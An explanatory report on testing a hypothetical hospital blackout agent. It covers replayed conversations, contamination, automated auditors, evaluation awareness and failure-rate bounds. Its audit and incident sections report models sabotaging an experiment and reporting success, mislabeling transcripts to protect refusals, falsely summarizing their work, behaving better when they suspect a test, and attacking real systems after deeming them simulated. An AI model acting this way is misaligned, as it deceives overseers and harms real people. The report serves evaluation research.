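How long such protection lasts depends on the method and on later training. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 internal features that could both cause and correct this kind of misbehavior, and penalized the model whenever fine-tuning strengthened them. This reduced misbehavior by 93% on average across six kinds of bad training data and achieved a better trade-off than preventative steering. With more rounds of training, the misbehavior gradually returned, apparently through other features in the same layer.

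Editing a model after fine-tuning works less well than editing it during fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, deleted a small group of persona directions throughout training on bad advice, and broad misbehavior fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on, so the deletion did not affect only the broad misbehavior. Deleting the same directions from the activations of an already trained model removed only about a third of the misbehavior, and three attempts to edit them out of its weights failed.

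### Where an edit is the right tool

An edit suits a narrow fault when someone knows the correct behavior and can test for it. If an exercise shows that the agent gives in to the most insistent manager, the network could steer against sycophancy for a few weeks while the developer prepares better training data. Sycophancy is one of the traits that steering changes most reliably. If the agent has the wrong tank size, adding a line to the prompt is safer than editing the weights, which makes sense only if the agent keeps ignoring the prompt. After either kind of edit, the network should rerun complete simulated blackouts, including parts unrelated to the fault.

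Someone has to work out a policy before any edit can apply it. DITTO needs a person to write the better answer, ROME needs the new fact before it can compute v, and steering needs prompts that describe both the wanted and the unwanted behavior. At hour 60, when one supply line could serve either the operation or the twelve ventilators, the doctors have not agreed on what the agent should do. They would have to agree before anyone could make an edit, and they could then write their decision down as a rule with its reasons.

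## Tests that stand in for missing real-world data

Once the doctors have settled what the agent should do at hour 60, the network has to check whether the agent does it. For most AI products, the developer would use held-out data. Suppose a shop sets aside 1,000 customer chats at random and its chatbot mishandles 20 of them. The shop can expect the chatbot to mishandle about 2% of similar chats, even if nobody understands how it works. The developer also doesn't have to list the situations that matter. If 3% of customers write in Portuguese, about 30 of the chats will be in Portuguese, even if the developer never thought to test that language.

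This only works if the test cases come from the same circumstances as later use and the model has not trained on very similar cases. The second condition is easy to break. If the network split its 44 hourly decisions at random, hour 17 of a blackout might go into the training data and hour 18, with nearly the same patients and fuel, into the test. The network therefore has to hold out whole blackouts, of which it has only three.

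For the third day it needs a stand-in test, which uses simulated, synthetic or related data because no real data exists. Such a test can support a claim about the agent, but a narrower one than "it will go wrong 2% of the time".

### Replaying old conversations

The best stand-in is a large set of records from a similar setting. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method for which Williams and colleagues built their simulated tools, tests a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one:

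1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and delete everything that came after them.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

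The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of changes in forbidden content more accurately than OpenAI's difficult prompts, which are real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content, such as hate speech, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), which is about what chance would give. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult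 prompts in 16.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure the error as

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

so a forecast that is twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, the fake web searches that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, an underestimate by a factor of 21. Assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, which did this 11 times per 100,000 replies, would have been off by a factor of only three.

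Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were not reliably better than assuming no change. They were closer to the actual rates in 11 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed a lot. The method seems most useful for noticing upcoming changes.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the users and the model were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5.

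OpenAI can fix much of that with better engineering. But the other source of error was small because people used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2, and a new deployment setting lacks that continuity. The researchers warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden growth in what a model can do. Claude 4's move from chat to agentic work was a change of this kind. Replaying old chats with Claude Opus 4 would probably have revealed no blackmail, because hardly any chat user had given a model access to a company's email account.

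### Borrowing someone else's records

A developer without its own records may be able to use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less.

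That accuracy is better than one might expect from such old data, in which about two-thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the old conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did. Some misbehavior evidently comes from the model itself and appears in almost any conversation. But for six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

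The hospital network could look for real-world records comparable to WildChat, such as the logs of another hospital group that went four days without grid power after a hurricane. The network could learn from these what tends to fail on the third day and in what order. The logs would be less informative about this agent's particular powers, because people made the decisions over the phone at the other group.

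### Contamination

If no records exist, someone has to write the test. The easiest way is to have the generator that produced the training scenarios write 1,000 more, and keep those out of training. The agent has never seen these scenarios, but the test is still contaminated because it has the same omissions as the training data.

Let p be the share of real situations that are of a kind the generator can produce. Let e₁ be the agent's error rate in those situations and e₂ its error rate in the rest. Then

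real error rate = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

The generated test measures the agent's error rate only in situations the generator covers. Suppose the generator covers 80% of what happens in a long blackout, and the agent goes wrong in 1% of those situations but in 40% of the others, because its training left out fuel shortages. Its real error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8%, while the test shows 1%. Running ten thousand more scenarios from the same generator would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 8.8%.

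Having a different model write the test scenarios doesn't help much if it works from the same specification. The network's three original rules don't mention fuel, so two models that each write scenarios to test those rules could both leave it out. A separate team should start from the job, using generator manuals, wiring plans and interviews with night staff, and consult the rules only to decide which answers are right. It should not see the training scenarios or the prompts that produced them. Training on near-copies of a test contaminates the test even more directly.

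Writing a test separately makes it better but not equivalent to real use. In OpenAI's work on covert actions, the improvement was still far larger on the separately written tests than in realistic conversations.

### Leaving out a whole family of scenarios

The developer can also omit a topic from training on purpose. For example, it can remove every scenario about fuel from the training data, train a copy of the agent on the rest, and test the copy on fuel shortages. The copy's error rate on these tests is a rough estimate of e₂, the error rate in situations that training missed.

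Jagadeesh and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they trained only on health data, and the benefits spread to other topics. gentic.news reports that training with no health or science data also raised scores on health benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests that hold out an attacker instead of a topic. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates.

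A family of problems that the developer thought to leave out may be easier than one that nobody thought of. The copy trained without fuel shortages is also not the agent the network would use, since the final version should train on them. The test therefore evaluates the training method, and it supports a claim such as "agents trained this way cope reasonably well with one kind of problem they have never practiced".

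### Why describing a scenario is not enough

The test that takes the least effort is to describe hour 60 to the agent and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answer reveals little about what an agent would actually do. They identify four ways in which a model answering a question differs from the same model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds information to a model and turns its output into actions.

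The first difference is in the inputs. A written description would state that twelve patients are on ventilators and that an operation has two hours to go, while a working agent would have to piece this together from bed lists, meter readings and a nurse's message about something else. In the paper's illustration, a model reads in a questionnaire that its replacement is coming tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent at the same company would learn of the replacement from a cheerful email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself.

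A model's outputs differ between questionnaires and agent tasks because a questionnaire usually offers a few options, whereas an agent builds its own course of action from many small commands that may each look harmless. An agent's earlier steps also affect the situation it faces later, while a questionnaire ends after one answer. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes information by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan.

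The paper cites experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, ordinary training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and regard the question as open. The trading clerk that had learned its charter but failed to follow it 87% of the time also supports their argument.

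In one study, however, staged tests ranked models almost exactly as real chat messages did. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misaligned behavior in models' replies to WildChat messages, and ranked the models by how often it found some. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an auditing tool that puts models through long staged scenarios, and found a rank correlation of 0.973. The researchers don't know whether the rankings match because a model's general safety shows up everywhere, even in brief chats, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as giving in too easily, rather than rare, serious ones.

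Even on the favorable reading, the network can use chat tests to help choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the chosen one will cut the wrong power line. Written questions are still a fast way to find gaps in the rules. Tests meant to support claims about what the agent does must have it act through its real control software.

### What goes wrong in simulated tests

Testing an agent in a simulation creates its own problems. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea documented several when they tested three models on 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds and scheduling meetings. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and scoring criteria, then each built its own software to run the tests (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*).

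The scores differed between the two versions. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's software and 35.0% on Korea's. On the six Korean scenarios, the most accurate model on one version was not the most accurate on the other. A developer with only one simulator would not know how much the simulator had affected a score.

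A language model played the user, and it sometimes made things up. In one run, the agent reported that it could not find the details of a flight it had tried to book. The simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number and flight times, and the agent carried on as if the booking existed. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started behaving like an assistant and offered to do the agent's job, though this usually passed after a few turns. The simulated user made up less when it was given more facts about its role.

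Occasionally the agent itself noticed signs that it was being tested. When a booking site would not open, one agent reasoned that it was in a test environment and filled the user's calendar with mock flights. If a hospital agent made up a meter reading for the same reason, the run would be invalid, whatever its score.

Another fault makes agents look safer than they are. In one task, an agent had to summarize software issues without leaking the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge model credited this as a protective measure. A human reviewer pointed out that the agent had never seen a secret, so the run hadn't tested whether it would leak one. Baek and colleagues exclude such cases from the safety score and report how often they occur. For one model, they made up 19.1% of the safety criteria.

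The same correction matters for the surgery rule. Suppose a conflict between an operation and a ventilator arises in 40 of 100 simulated blackouts, and the agent handles 38 of those conflicts correctly. Its score is 38 out of 40, or 95%. Counting the other 60 blackouts as successes would raise the score to 98%, and would give 100% to an agent so slow that it never reached a conflict.

The judge model otherwise did well, agreeing with human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's, probably because the criteria were narrow and factual, such as whether an email contained a particular key. It could also see the agent's commands, which was important because agents' reports of what they had done were unreliable. One agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account and then reported that it had kept them private. The network should likewise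 score its agent from the simulated power logs and ignore the agent's summary of the night.

### Automated auditors

A fixed scenario tests one course of events. An automated auditor is a model that plays the people and tools around the agent over many turns and adapts to what the agent does. A researcher writes the starting situation, reads the transcripts, and revises the situation to look for worse behavior.

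Lynch and colleagues searched this way in the summer of 2026, using Petri on models from six developers. They found four kinds of failure, some of them in Claude models that had perfect scores on the older blackmail evaluation.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 but told the team each time.

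In another scenario, the founder of a failed startup wants help covering up a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8. In some runs, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and used the founder's laptop to write to investors and warn them. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company had published a misleading safety result. When the system blocked its emails to outsiders, the model gave the evidence to a frightened employee and drafted a post for her.

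The older evaluation could not have found these failures because it gave models only their own survival or goals as reasons to misbehave. These models failed by being too obliging or by acting on a moral objection without permission. The hospital agent could also act on a moral objection. If the doctors decide the operation should finish, the agent might move the power anyway because it cares about the twelve ventilator patients, then log the move as a fault.

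The fourth failure affects the tests themselves. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label only whether it had followed the order. When told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labeled 85.6% of the transcripts compliant. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it mislabeled 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a label at all. Claude Opus 4.6, working as the auditor, mislabeled all ten of its own audits under the first condition and none under the reversed one.

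A judge that sympathizes with the hospital agent could hide its disobedience in the same way. The network should not tell the judge what the labels are for, should let it decline to answer, and should have doctors check some of its verdicts.

An audit can show that a failure is possible, but the failure rates it measures are not very informative. The researchers adjusted their scenarios until particular models misbehaved, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked for the version that would have made it misbehave. They want developers to build fixed, shared versions of such scenarios. These would make comparisons fairer, but they would become familiar to models over time, as the blackmail test did.

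### Getting more from the real records

The 44 real decisions are a small sample, but they come from actual blackouts rather than a generator. The network can replay them much as OpenAI replays conversations, by giving the agent everything the controller knew at a given hour and asking it for the next allocation. To avoid testing the agent on blackouts it was trained on, the developer would train three copies, each with a different blackout left out, and replay the omitted blackout to each copy.

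An agent that always favored the largest hospital would match the controllers perfectly, so matching them isn't enough to pass. Doctors should compare the agent's allocation with the controller's without knowing which is which. They should also see some altered records, in which the ventilator patients are at a small hospital. If two doctors often disagree about the same hour, the policy needs more work before anyone can grade an agent on it.

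A single bad event can also become a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company built a new evaluation with the same temptation, using a task so hard that the model might go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra resists this temptation in similar tests. In a later note to the system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also found low misbehavior rates for Astra, but Transformer quotes it as saying that these were no "substantial evidence" either way, given how often the model suspected it was being tested.

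### Back-testing

A developer can also use old records to check how well the network builds its tests. In back-testing, the developer applies the method using only what people knew before some data arrived, then compares the result with what happened. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

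The network could test its scenario writers on the 31-hour blackout. A team that had neither worked through that blackout nor read the reports on it would write scenarios for a long blackout, using only the records of the 4-hour and 9-hour ones. The team would then list the problems that came up after hour 9 of the 31-hour blackout. If the scenarios covered six out of ten of these problems, the network could estimate p, the share of real situations its scenario writers can foresee, at roughly 0.6.

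The 60% is better treated as an upper guess, because it is based on a single jump, from 9 hours to 31. Going from 31 to 96 is about the same proportional jump, but it may bring different kinds of trouble, such as exhausted staff and empty fuel depots.

### A test plan for the blackout agent

The network could run these tests in roughly this order, starting with the ones that might send it back to rewrite the policy or the simulator:

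| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Doctors compare the agent's allocations with the controllers' for the 44 recorded hours, using copies that had not trained on the blackout in question | In the first 31 hours of a blackout, agents trained this way decide about as well as the controllers did |
| A team forecasts the 31-hour blackout from the two shorter ones | The network's scenario writers can foresee a known share of the problems in a longer blackout |
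| A copy trained without fuel scenarios faces fuel shortages | The training carries over to at least one kind of problem it left out |
| The final agent runs four-day blackouts written by a separate team, through its real control software | The agent follows the doctors' policy in the third-day situations that this team imagined |
| The same blackouts run on a second simulator that other engineers built | The score does not depend on the quirks of one simulator |
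| An automated auditor plays managers, engineers and the duty controller | A search of this size found no way to talk the agent into breaking the policy |

The network should write down each claim and its passing score before running any tests. If the developer trains the agent on the scenarios it failed, the separate team has to write new ones.

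## Models that can tell a test from real use

Most of the network's tests assume that the agent acts the same in a simulated blackout as in a real one. If it detects the simulation and behaves better there, a good score shows only how it acts when it recognizes a test.

Let r be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, a its error rate in those runs, and b its error rate in the others. Then

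measured error rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose the agent never breaks the doctors' policy when it suspects a test, but breaks it 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 95% of the tests, the measured violation rate is 0.5%. In real blackouts, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate is 9.5%. Recognizing tests wouldn't distort the measurement if the agent broke the policy equally often whether or not it suspected one, so a developer needs to know both how often a model recognizes tests and whether it then acts differently.

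### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize a test. One way to measure it is to show a model a complete transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This measures whether the model can make the distinction when asked, which it may never do unprompted during a task.

Another way to measure this is to count how often a model says, unprompted, that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Researchers usually have a second model search the first model's written reasoning for such remarks. The count can be too low because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

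The broadest measure covers what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. In one example, a model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see the code run, and decided to comply. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is in a test, and it may behave worse wherever it thinks nobody is looking.

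Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2, with separate copies of the same model as the detectors:

| Source of the transcripts | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
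| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| A private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector recognized 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every traditional test, including two that the table omits. The other two measures varied much more. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned an alignment test but reasoned about its grading or oversight in three-quarters of the runs. A developer who counted only explicit mentions of a test would have thought these tests fairly convincing.

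### Realism that comes from real users

Replayed conversations look real because real people wrote most of them. The result in the table is also a favorable case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

A developer without past conversations can still remove the obvious clues. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But another language model usually has to write the rest of the test. Anthropic notes that the people in its simulated scenarios can sound like a language model, and that a model that notices this is justified in concluding it is in a test.

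The hospital network has no real logs beyond hour 31, so it would have to invent later events, and these would look suspicious. A scenario with twelve ventilator patients, one operation, a single supply line and a dead phone would sound like an ethics exam even if it really happened.

### Awareness in newer models

OpenAI tracked metagaming during part of o3's training, a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, explicit awareness of the test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the model had not trained on alignment scenarios. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length. Working out what a scorer rewards helps with almost any scored task, so further reinforcement learning may well keep encouraging it.

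o3's rate of misaligned actions stayed high in many scenarios even when it was aware of being tested. A model can also misjudge what its testers want. It may recognize an alignment test and conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass, including the dangerous one it should refuse. In that case, a is higher than b, and the test makes the model look worse than it is.

After the later training, which included safety training, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log. The model may have started behaving well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which had happened.

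According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra showed much more verbalized evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In November 2026, OpenAI found still more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. He takes this as a sign that alignment got worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, because they don't measure how differently the model acts when it suspects a test. Either way, developers should now plan for a model that recognizes nearly every staged test.

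### The safe-to-dangerous shift

However closely a test imitates real use, it has to limit the harm that an agent nobody trusts yet can do, whereas a useful deployment has to give the agent some power to affect the world. Safety researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. An agent that could tell whether its actions had real consequences could use that alone to distinguish a test from real use.

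The hospital agent's commands go to a simulator during testing and open and close switches in real use. The agent can't see the switches, but it can look for things that would be too hard to fake, such as years of consistent records from thousands of patients. A deceptive model wouldn't have to recognize every real situation. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it saw something that no tester could have arranged. It could also wait, because the evidence is much stronger after a year of storms and staff changes than on the first day of real use, which looks much like the last day of testing.

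Models that can tell a test from real use are mainly a worry if they deliberately mislead their testers, which may be hard to do if researchers can inspect their internal activity. However, training could also lead a model to behave differently in tests without any planning, for example by making it more careful when a prompt looks like an exam.

### Can anyone put a limit on recognition?

Current models can't pick up every possible clue that they are being tested. If a developer could establish an upper limit on a model's ability to recognize tests, it could improve the tests until the model couldn't tell them from real use. One proposal is to have skilled people search for anything that distinguishes the two. If they find nothing, a model of roughly human ability probably won't either.

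The network could try this with its own controllers by mixing hours from the 31-hour blackout with simulated ones and asking them which are real. The controllers would probably notice if a simulated engineer never swore. A model might detect other clues, such as timestamps that are too evenly spaced, and it has been trained on far more published tests than any controller has read. The proposal's supporters accept that it leaves many clues and strategies uncovered.

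Confirming such a limit requires deployment data, which the developer lacks. To find out whether a model behaves differently in deployment, the developer would have to deploy it. The developer could simulate a deployment and check whether the model can distinguish it from an ordinary test, but a capable model could correctly recognize both as tests.

The developer might instead argue that a model that can't tell the pretend deployment from a test should also fail to tell a real deployment from a test, because the real one would be harder to distinguish. But this assumes that the developer knows how hard a real deployment is to recognize, and one oversight can make it trivial. For example, if every simulated blackout takes place in 2026, the agent can recognize a real one in 2027 from the date.

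### Taking reality for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they got into the systems of real organizations.

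Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, so that the fictional company would install it. It noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

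Anthropic published a further assessment of the incidents in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to the plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

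An unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether its internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping was weaker evidence of good judgment than it seemed in Anthropic's first account.

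The other two models made a different mistake by assuming that their targets were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed this even though it knew that its target was a real company. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access lowered this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator lowered it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked machines under the same assumption in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

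In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now considers the models' conduct misaligned because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. In 19% of cases where it called its surroundings simulated, an analysis of its internal activity found signs that it considered them real, but Anthropic regards this as weak evidence. Such incidents are rare, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

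### What this means for simulated practice

Anthropic suspects that training contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, which did take place in a sandbox, it paid with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway".

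The hospital agent would be in a similar position. It would have gone through 100,000 simulated blackouts and no real ones, so it would have been right every time to assume it was in a simulation. At hour 60 of its first long real blackout, facing a dilemma that looked like an exam question, it might take a risk with the ventilators because it thought the patients were fictional.

The same belief makes test results hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake. These runs should still count against the model, even though it might behave well when the stakes are real, because a model that can't reliably tell whether the stakes are real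 shouldn't act recklessly whenever it thinks they aren't.

A model's belief that its situation isn't real can also mislead its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The network's monitor should therefore also judge the agent's commands without reading the agent's explanations.

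### Remedies

More realistic scenarios are worthwhile because many of the clues are easy to remove, but realism can conflict with safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there. Connecting the hospital agent to real switches would make a test very convincing but put patients at risk.

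Steering could help show whether a model's recognition of a test affects its score. A developer could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from real use, subtract it during a test, and see whether misbehavior rises. If it does, the original score probably depended partly on recognition, although steering can also damage other behavior. If nothing changes, the developer may have found the wrong direction. Finding the right one requires examples of real use, and a direction derived from published tests might represent only their exam-like format.

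OpenAI warns that penalizing a model for reasoning about being tested, or training against probes that detect such reasoning internally, may only teach the model to avoid detection. The model would then mention tests less often even if it recognized just as many.

Training the model to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test seems more promising. Anthropic has environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider set of alignment environments, starting from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of some of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it feared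 they were making the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The scores come from simulated tests, so the model may have learned to be careful only in situations that look like its training.

Models also need a way to stop. When researchers gave the unreleased model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it stopped in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Reminders of the limits also help, but their effect fades quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The hospital agent should therefore receive its limits with every hourly update, along with a statement that real patients may depend on its decision.

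The network can also run each simulated blackout twice, once with the word "exercise" on the agent's screen and once without. The allocations should be the same apart from ordinary variation between runs. A consistent difference would reveal a problem even when the doctors don't know which allocation is better. This comparison tests only the clues that someone thought to vary, and an agent that recognized both versions as simulations would pass.

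## What a clean test record proves, and how to gather the first real cases

Suppose the agent runs 3,000 simulated four-day blackouts, and the doctors find no breach of their policy in any of them. The network's managers want to know how often the agent will break the policy in a real blackout. The test record supports a precise claim about simulated blackouts but only a very weak one about real ones.

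### The bound from a clean record

Let f be the chance that the agent breaks the policy in one blackout. If n blackouts are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − f)ⁿ. A large f would make a long clean record very unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any f that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest f that remains satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

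For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The 3,000 simulated runs therefore put the failure rate in the simulator below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the agent had handled three real blackouts without a breach, its real failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 real blackouts without a breach, which would take about 900 years at one blackout every three years.

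Medical researchers have the same problem with small trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug. At a certain starting dose, it permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the formula gives an upper limit of 28% on the rate of hearing loss, at 90% confidence. That is enough to justify a larger trial, although one patient in four could still lose hearing despite the treatment. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects.

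### What counts as a trial

The formula applies only to independent trials. If the network ran 30 starting situations 100 times each, a weakness tied to one situation would show up in many of that situation's runs or in none, so the effective number of trials could be closer to 30 than to 3,000. With 30 trials, the limit would be 9.5%. The 44 recorded hours are not 44 independent trials either.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a study reports zero events, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the judge reviewing the simulated blackouts misses half of all breaches, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If an operation competes with a ventilator for power in only 1,200 of the 3,000 runs, the limit for handling that conflict is 0.25%.

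### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was at least that safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). Paddock told Automotive Fleet that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million. He and Kalra concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release.

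Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached that distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million miles without a driver. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The 841 and the 82% together imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025.

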